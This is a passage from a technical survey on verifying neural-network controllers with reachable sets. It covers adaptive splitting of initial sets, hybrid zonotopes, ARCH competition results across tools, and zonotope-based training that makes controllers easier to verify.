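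Harapanahalli and colleagues choose the splits during the run instead. Their contraction-guided method follows each box for a fraction of the control period, a tenth in their vehicle test, and extrapolates its growth. If a box widens by 5 percent in that tenth, the extrapolated growth over the full period is 63 percent. If the predicted width exceeds a limit set by the user, the method returns to the start of the period and cuts the box in half along every dimension. This concentrates the cuts where and when the boxes grow fastest.

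Bounding the network usually takes most of the running time. To save time, the method can reuse the bounds computed for a large box in all its pieces, since bounds that hold on the whole box also hold on any part of it. The user sets separate limits on how often to split the box and how often to rerun CROWN.

The method was faster and tighter than its competitors on the point mass, here controlled by a network with two hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons. The table gives the area of the final set for each method at a coarse and a fine setting.

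| Method | Coarse: time | Coarse: area | Fine: time | Fine: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | 0.079 s | 0.10 | 0.833 s | 0.0075 |
| Same interval method, uniform grid | 0.259 s | 0.15 | 1.466 s | 0.0090 |
| Reach-LP, uniform grid | 0.212 s | 0.15 | 3.149 s | 0.010 |
| Reach-LP, greedy | 0.913 s | 0.53 | 2.164 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.956 s | 0.54 | 3.681 s | 0.012 |

The paper lists the Reach-LP grids as 4 and 16. These are probably the numbers of pieces per dimension, for totals of 16 and 256, because the second grid took 15 times as long as the first. In its fine setting, the greedy method ran Reach-LP 205 times and still gave a much larger set than the uniform grid. Contraction-guided cuts had a smaller advantage on a vehicle with four state variables, where one setting took 22 percent less time than the non-adaptive version and gave a volume only 2 percent smaller.

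Halving a box along every dimension creates 2ⁿ pieces, which is 64 for six state variables. Trapiello and colleagues cut only one initial symbol at a time, so each cut adds one piece. Their symbolic zonotopes keep the initial symbols throughout the run, so the final set shows how much each symbol affects it. The method divides the length of each symbol's final generator by the length of its initial one and cuts the symbol with the largest ratio. This ratio measures sensitivity, so an uncertainty that grows from 0.01 to 0.1 ranks above one that grows from 1 to 2, although the second contributes far more to the final size.

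More splitting is unlikely to help if the symbols for approximation errors contribute little to the final set but the property still fails. The method depends on the initial symbols, so order reduction must never remove them, even when their effect becomes small.

Trapiello and colleagues used this method to prove the double-pendulum property whose proof had failed without splitting, using 20 pieces and taking 5.12 seconds. On a small network that models a robot arm, they proved one property with eight cuts, when the fewest possible was seven. Of the roughly 366,000 possible ways to make eight cuts, fewer than one in a thousand would have worked.

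Branch and bound uses the property being checked to decide which pieces to discard. To find the largest value of an expression over the initial set, it computes an upper bound for each piece and evaluates the expression at sample points. A piece whose upper bound is below the largest sampled value cannot contain the maximum, so the method drops it and splits one of the remaining pieces.

ReachLipBnB, in the last row of the table, computes its upper bounds from a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose the output changes by at most 1 per unit of input, and two pieces of radius 0.25 have values of 0.2 and 0.8 at their centres. Their upper bounds are 0.45 and 1.05. The first piece needs no further work because its upper bound is below 0.8, a value the output reaches in the second piece.

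### Splitting on graphics processors

The pieces are independent, so a graphics processor can analyse many at once. Both DiffReach and the verifier by Li and colleagues do this. For DiffReach's robot arm, analysing 512 pieces took about seven times as long as analysing one.

This makes splitting much more practical but does not change how the number of pieces grows with the number of dimensions. The arm has 40 state variables, and cutting each of them just once would give about a trillion pieces. A processor that could handle 10,000 times as many pieces in the same time would allow a grid only 4.6 times finer per dimension with six variables, and 2.2 times finer with twelve. Parallel hardware therefore works best with a method that selects a few dimensions to cut.

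### Hybrid zonotopes with adjustable accuracy

A hybrid zonotope represents the on and off cases of each unstable neuron with a binary generator, so an analyst can reduce computation by choosing which neurons to treat exactly. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) provides two settings for making this choice.

The relaxation parameter γ ranges from 0, where every neuron is exact, to 1, where no neuron needs a binary generator. For a neuron with inputs from l to u, the method divides the smaller of |l| and u by the larger. If the ratio is at most γ, it replaces the exact ReLU graph with the triangle around it, which removes the binary generator. As γ increases, the method relaxes neurons with lopsided input ranges first because their triangles are thin. For inputs from −0.1 to 1, the largest gap between the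 triangle and the ReLU graph is 0.09, compared with 0.5 for inputs from −1 to 1.

The tolerance δ controls the removal of whole neurons. An optimisation program groups neurons whose outputs stay within similar narrow ranges, and the method replaces each output with an interval that it adds to the next layer. This shrinks the network, but the method no longer tracks how those outputs depend on the state. If both settings are zero, the reachable sets are exact.

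Zhang and colleagues tested different tolerances on a ground robot with four state variables and a controller of 100 neurons, with γ = 0. Exact analysis of five steps took 47 seconds. Tolerances of 4 and 6 percent of the widest neuron range in each layer left at most 13 neurons at any step, but the runs took 63 and 70 seconds and gave larger sets. They say that looser settings generally save time, but these did not, possibly because a larger set at one step leaves more neurons unstable at the next. It therefore makes sense to time the exact analysis before loosening either setting.

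## Measured results across tools and controllers

Researchers usually test a new method on problems and computers they choose themselves, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The annual ARCH competition, the source of the cruise-control problem, runs every tool on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. The 2026 competition covered four tools and 12 benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools and note that the chosen benchmarks may suit some tools better than others.

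### The 2026 competition

Several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition, so there are 23 separate problems. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of them with a proof or a counterexample, CORA 20, JuliaReach 15 and immrax 6. Eight of the 23 are variants of one small aircraft collision-avoidance problem, and the tools took less than half a second on each variant.

The other benchmarks are more informative about sets:

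- **TORA.** A moving mass stabilises a cart. With a ReLU controller, all four state variables must stay within ±2 for 20 seconds. With a tanh controller, the cart must reach a goal region within five seconds.
- **Unicycle.** A simple car must reach a small region around the origin within ten seconds, almost at rest and pointing in the right direction.
- **Double pendulum.** A two-link pendulum starts with both angles and both angular velocities between 1.0 and 1.3. All four must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second.
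- **Quadrotor.** The model has 12 state variables. The positions and velocities start within ±0.4, and the angles and rotation rates start at exactly zero. The altitude must settle between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds.
- **Docking.** For 40 seconds, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches another craft.
- **CartPole.** Between 8 and 10 seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001.

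The table gives times in seconds, with the number of pieces in brackets where Sasaki and colleagues report it. A dash means they list no result.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 65.6 (240) | – |
| TORA, tanh | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) | – |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Undecided | 67 (225) | 825 (72) | – |
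| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | Undecided | – |
| Docking | Undecided | – | Undecided | – |
| CartPole | Smaller set only | Undecided | – | – |

No set representation performed best in every case. On the quadrotor, CORA, which used polynomial zonotopes, was about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which combined Taylor models with linear bounds, even though CROWN-Reach analysed its 1,024 pieces in parallel. JuliaReach, which used Taylor models and zonotopes, could prove the property only when the positions and velocities started within ±0.004. That initial set is 100 times narrower than the full one in each of six dimensions and has a trillionth of its volume.

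The order reverses on the double pendulum. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved the property by splitting the initial set, while CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without proving or disproving it. CORA can also split sets, so a longer run that split the set into more pieces might have succeeded. The benchmark's other controller, which the organisers call more robust, has to meet tighter limits, and all three tools found a counterexample within six seconds.

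The two TORA rows show that the controller affects how much splitting a tool needs. JuliaReach needed 240 pieces for the ReLU controller because the approximation errors were hard to control. It needed no splitting for the tanh controller, although that problem also has a smaller initial set and a shorter time horizon.

No tool solved the docking problem for the full initial set, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The initial set also leaves very little margin. At its nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 metres from its target and moves at up to 0.396 metres per second, while the limit there is 0.403. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities, which lowers the top starting speed to 0.198 metres per second. In CORA's run, the computed set diverged over the 40-second time horizon, even though the simulated trajectories looked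 stable.

CartPole is hard because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 control periods, each of which can add error. CORA proved the property in 227 seconds after each radius of the initial box was cut to 40 percent of its original length, which leaves 2.6 percent of the original volume. GoTube, a statistical tool, avoids this accumulation of error because it does not pass errors from one time step to the next, but its bounds hold only with a confidence level that the user chooses. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024) gives CartPole as an example of a problem GoTube can handle.

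### Limits of the comparison

The tools differ in more than the shape of their sets. CORA runs in MATLAB, JuliaReach runs in Julia, and immrax compiles its programs for parallel hardware. Each team also tunes its tool for each problem. JuliaReach's error tolerance, for example, ranged from 10⁻⁹ on the pendulums to 0.5 on the docking problem. A difference between two tools' results in the table could come from the set representation, the plant solver, the splitting strategy or the time a team spent on tuning.

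Some tools also solved slightly different problems. immrax updates the control continuously instead of holding it constant between samples, which changes the result for a single pendulum that must swing into a target range within half a second. The other three tools proved that the pendulum arrives in time. With continuous feedback, it arrives too late, and immrax found a counterexample. On a rigid-body attitude control problem, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a violation in their table but describe it as a proof in the text.

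Among these continuous-time benchmarks, only the unicycle has a disturbance that acts throughout the run, an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that changes over time, although one this small may not have changed the result.

In the aircraft problem, the pilot may choose from a set of accelerations after each advisory, but the tools fix the choice in advance, either always the middle value or always the worst. At an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe with the middle value and found a violation with the worst one. An analysis that used only the middle value would have missed that violation.

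Every initial set in the competition is a box or a list of boxes, and the controllers receive the state without noise. The competition includes no correlated estimation errors, for which an ellipsoid or a tilted zonotope should help most. The networks are also small, with at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The results help in choosing a tool when the starting box is known and the sensors are accurate, but they are weak evidence about noisy or correlated measurements.

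### Changes since 2025

The 2026 competition reused the previous year's benchmarks and hardware, and the returning tools solved essentially the same problems. JuliaReach's running times changed the most, after its developers rewrote their Taylor-model software.

| JuliaReach | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
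| Unicycle | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Rigid-body attitude | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |

The method used the same shapes and the same numbers of pieces in both years. If better software alone can make a tool 2 to 3.5 times faster, a gap of that size between two tools is weak evidence that one shape is better than the other.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) includes results for a fifth tool, NNV, which used star sets. NNV proved the TORA property for the ReLU controller in 25 seconds, about nine times faster than JuliaReach did that year using zonotopes and 240 pieces. For the tanh controller, NNV needed 768 pieces and 64 seconds, while JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds without splitting. A star set can describe the exact triangle around a ReLU but has no such advantage for a smooth curve, which may explain these results, though the two tools also analyse the plant differently.

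NNV's sets were too loose for several harder problems. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list no NNV verdict for the unicycle, double pendulum, quadrotor, docking or CartPole problems. On the single pendulum, which has only two state variables, NNV needed 1,400 pieces and 99 seconds.

### Training with norm balls

All these comparisons take the controller as given. An engineer who can still train the controller can also make its reachable sets easier to compute.

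Researchers developed this idea for image classifiers, which should give the same label to every image in a maximum-norm ball around a training image. The simplest way to train for this is adversarial training, which searches each ball for an image the network misclassifies and trains on it. TRADES, a well-known version, adds a penalty that pushes the boundaries between classes away from the training images. Adversarial training makes attacks less successful, but robustness remains difficult to prove because the search may miss the worst image.

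Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers the entire ball of images. It passes the box through the network with interval arithmetic and finds the worst output within the resulting bounds. Training then lowers the loss at that output. If the worst output gives the right label, every image in the ball does too. However, the bounds can be so loose that they include outputs the network would never produce, and training on these reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. SABR, a later method, reduces this problem by propagating a smaller box inside the ball.

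### Training with zonotopes

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, replace the intervals with zonotopes. Their loss function uses the whole output set, with one term for its position, which rewards correct answers, and another for its size, which rewards robustness. An earlier method, DiffAI, also used zonotopes in training, but only to find tighter bounds on the worst output.

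The version for a network with a single output is easiest to follow. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

loss = ½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(2|g₁| + … + 2|gₖ|)

Here y is the desired output, c is the centre of the output zonotope, the gᵢ are its generators, and ε is the radius of the input ball. The sum inside the logarithm is the width of the output set, and η determines how much that width counts.

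Suppose the generators are 0.3 and −0.1, so the width is 0.8. The derivative of the logarithm of the width is 1/0.4 = 2.5 with respect to the first generator and −2.5 with respect to the second. Gradient descent therefore moves both generators towards zero, which shrinks the set. Ordinary training uses one gradient for the output, whereas this method uses one for the centre and one for each generator. Together they form a zonotope of gradients that pull the points of the set towards its centre. The method then passes these gradients back through the layers to update the weights.

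Koller and colleagues compared the methods on four image datasets. They counted an image as verified if a single zonotope pass, without splitting, proved that the network classifies it correctly under every change within the ball. Each cell gives the accuracy on unchanged images and then the verified share, both in percent.

| Images | IBP | SABR | Zonotope training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 97.8 / 95.6 | 97.9 / 92.8 | 98.8 / 95.9 |
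| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 46.5 / 36.8 | 54.2 / 40.0 | 63.9 / 37.8 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 72.3 / 46.9 | 81.8 / 12.6 | 82.7 / 39.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 200 kinds of object | 9.6 / 2.9 | 13.7 / 3.7 | 16.7 / 0.02 |

Zonotope training was the most accurate of the three methods on every dataset. It had the highest share of verified images only on MNIST, where its lead over IBP was smaller than the variation between runs. On TinyImageNet, the verifier certified almost no images for it. TRADES was more accurate than all three, with 83.0 percent on CIFAR-10, but the verifier could not certify any images for it on any dataset.

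The choice of verifier affects these figures. Researchers normally check SABR networks with a slower method that splits the problem into cases, so a single pass puts SABR at a disadvantage. Koller and colleagues chose a single pass because they wanted networks that are quick to verify. This aim is sensible for a control loop, because the analysis has to pass a set through the network at every control period.

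The weight on the size of the output set must also be chosen carefully. On MNIST, raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased the verified share from 89.4 to 94.0 percent but reduced accuracy from 98.9 to 97.6 percent. Raising it further to 0.3 lowered the verified share to 88.9 percent and accuracy to 96.6 percent.

### Set-based reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning provides no list of correct outputs, so Wendl and colleagues adapt the method to an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the network that controls the system. The critic is a second network that estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. With sets, training works as follows:

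1. Place a maximum-norm ball of radius ε around the current state and store it as a zonotope.
2. Pass the zonotope through the actor to get a set of possible actions.
3. Carry out the action at the centre of that set and record the reward and the next state.
4. Update the actor with the usual gradient at the centre, plus a penalty on the width of the action set.

In a more demanding variant, the critic also receives sets, and the penalty includes the width of its output.

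Wendl and colleagues evaluated controllers by using CORA to compute reachable sets with a new observation error at every step. In their main tests, the reward decreases as the system gets farther from a target state, so taking the worst state in each reachable set gives a guaranteed minimum for the total reward. Unlike the competition benchmarks, this evaluation includes sensor noise throughout the run, although the errors still lie in a box.

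The tests covered a navigation task, a quadrotor that moves only up and down, a quadrotor in a vertical plane, and an inverted pendulum. Observation errors could be up to nine times as large for the set-trained controllers as for the others before verification failed. Controllers trained on adversarial examples did better against the attacks they had trained on, but their guaranteed rewards were no better than those from standard training.

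The competing methods all trained on individual perturbed observations, so the comparison does not show whether zonotopes work better than interval bounds or linear relaxation during reinforcement learning. A comparison with Zhang and colleagues' training penalty, which uses linear relaxation, would have tested this more directly.

Set-based training can also reduce performance. The variant that penalises only the actor's output gave the strongest guarantees at high noise but made the controllers less aggressive. The one-dimensional quadrotor, for example, climbed more slowly to its goal. With little or no noise, such controllers can do worse than those from standard training. Giving some weight to the critic's output recovered much of the lost performance while keeping most of the robustness.

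Training with sets also takes longer. On the navigation task, ten rounds of training took 2.35 seconds with the standard method, 4.35 seconds with sets in the actor alone, and 12.43 seconds with sets in both networks. An engineer trains a controller only occasionally, so a fivefold increase may be acceptable if it makes verification practical.

The method does not guarantee a safe controller, so verification is still necessary. Current tools cannot compute a guaranteed reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, so Wendl and colleagues could only show that the set-trained controller withstood random noise and attacks better.

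### One task, two controllers

The competition's navigation task has two controllers, one from standard training and one from set-based training. A robot starts within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) in each coordinate. It must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 in both coordinates and be within 0.5 of the origin in each coordinate after six seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and act every 0.2 seconds.

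| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s (640 pieces) | 22 s (25 pieces) |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | – | 33 s (225 pieces) |

Set-based training made verification 181 times faster in CORA, which needed repeated splitting for the standard controller, and six times faster in CROWN-Reach. JuliaReach found a proof only for the set-trained controller. Verification times in CORA and CROWN-Reach differed by a factor of three on the standard controller and ten on the set-trained one. On this task, how the controller was trained mattered at least about as much as the choice between these tools.

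The CROWN-Reach result suggests that the benefit of training with zonotopes is not limited to zonotope-based verification tools, because CROWN-Reach does not propagate zonotopes. In 2025, NNV, which uses star sets, also verified the set-trained controller, in 405 seconds, but not the standard one. Smaller action sets help all these tools because they leave less uncertainty to propagate through the plant analysis.

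The evidence comes from one pair of controllers on one task with four state variables. The two controllers may also take different routes, and a route farther from the obstacle is easier to verify regardless of set size. The competition results do not include rewards, so they do not show whether the set-trained robot is slower or less accurate.

Xu and colleagues mention a training method that uses constrained zonotopes to keep a network's outputs out of chosen unsafe regions. They consider reachability analysis during training relatively underexplored compared with its use for checking finished controllers.

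### Changing only the shape

To measure the effect of a set's shape, a test has to keep the network, the task and the rest of the program fixed. Koller and colleagues ran a test close to this on MNIST, keeping their training procedure and changing only how it propagates sets through the network. One version used intervals and two used zonotopes. The zonotope versions differed in how they enclosed an activation function. One used the DeepZ rule of Singh and colleagues, and the other used a new rule that follows the straight line between the two ends of the function's graph.

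| Propagation during training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 97.77 | 96.11 | 95.35 ± 0.27 |
| Zonotopes, DeepZ rule | 98.36 | 96.60 | 94.44 ± 2.57 |
| Zonotopes, new rule | 98.60 | 97.13 | 96.13 ± 0.13 |

Switching from intervals to zonotopes with the new rule for enclosing activation functions raised the verified share by 0.8 percentage points. With the DeepZ rule, zonotopes had a lower average share than intervals, although results varied widely between runs and the best zonotope run beat the best interval run. The choice of rule therefore made at least as much difference as the choice of set shape. Koller and colleagues attribute the new rule's advantage to its smaller approximation errors, and they prove that these errors are smaller for S-shaped functions such as tanh.

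Changing the input set from the full maximum-norm ball to a smaller zonotope, whose generators came from adversarial attacks, raised the verified share from 93.83 to 94.03 percent and left accuracy almost unchanged. The small gain could come from the zonotope's different size or its different shape.

These results are for image classifiers, which process each input once. In a control loop, a small overestimate of the set can grow at every step, so the effect of the set's shape could be much larger. Some closed-loop experiments, such as Xie and Alanwar's comparison of Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials, isolate one part of the representation. Kousik and colleagues' path test compared whole shapes, but no neural network controlled the robot.

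Trapiello and colleagues extend their symbolic zonotopes to polynotopes, which keep polynomial as well as linear dependencies. Running both methods on the same closed loop would allow a fairer comparison and show how much the nonlinear terms add.

The normotopes of Harapanahalli and Coogan would allow a similar test of norm balls. One theorem covers the maximum norm, the 1-norm and every differentiable norm, including the Euclidean one. A program could change only the norm and its growth rate, keeping the same centre trajectory and rule for updating the shape matrix. This would compare tilted boxes, tilted diamonds and ellipsoids. Computing time would matter as well as the size of the sets, because a diamond in six dimensions has 64 faces, compared with 12 for a box.
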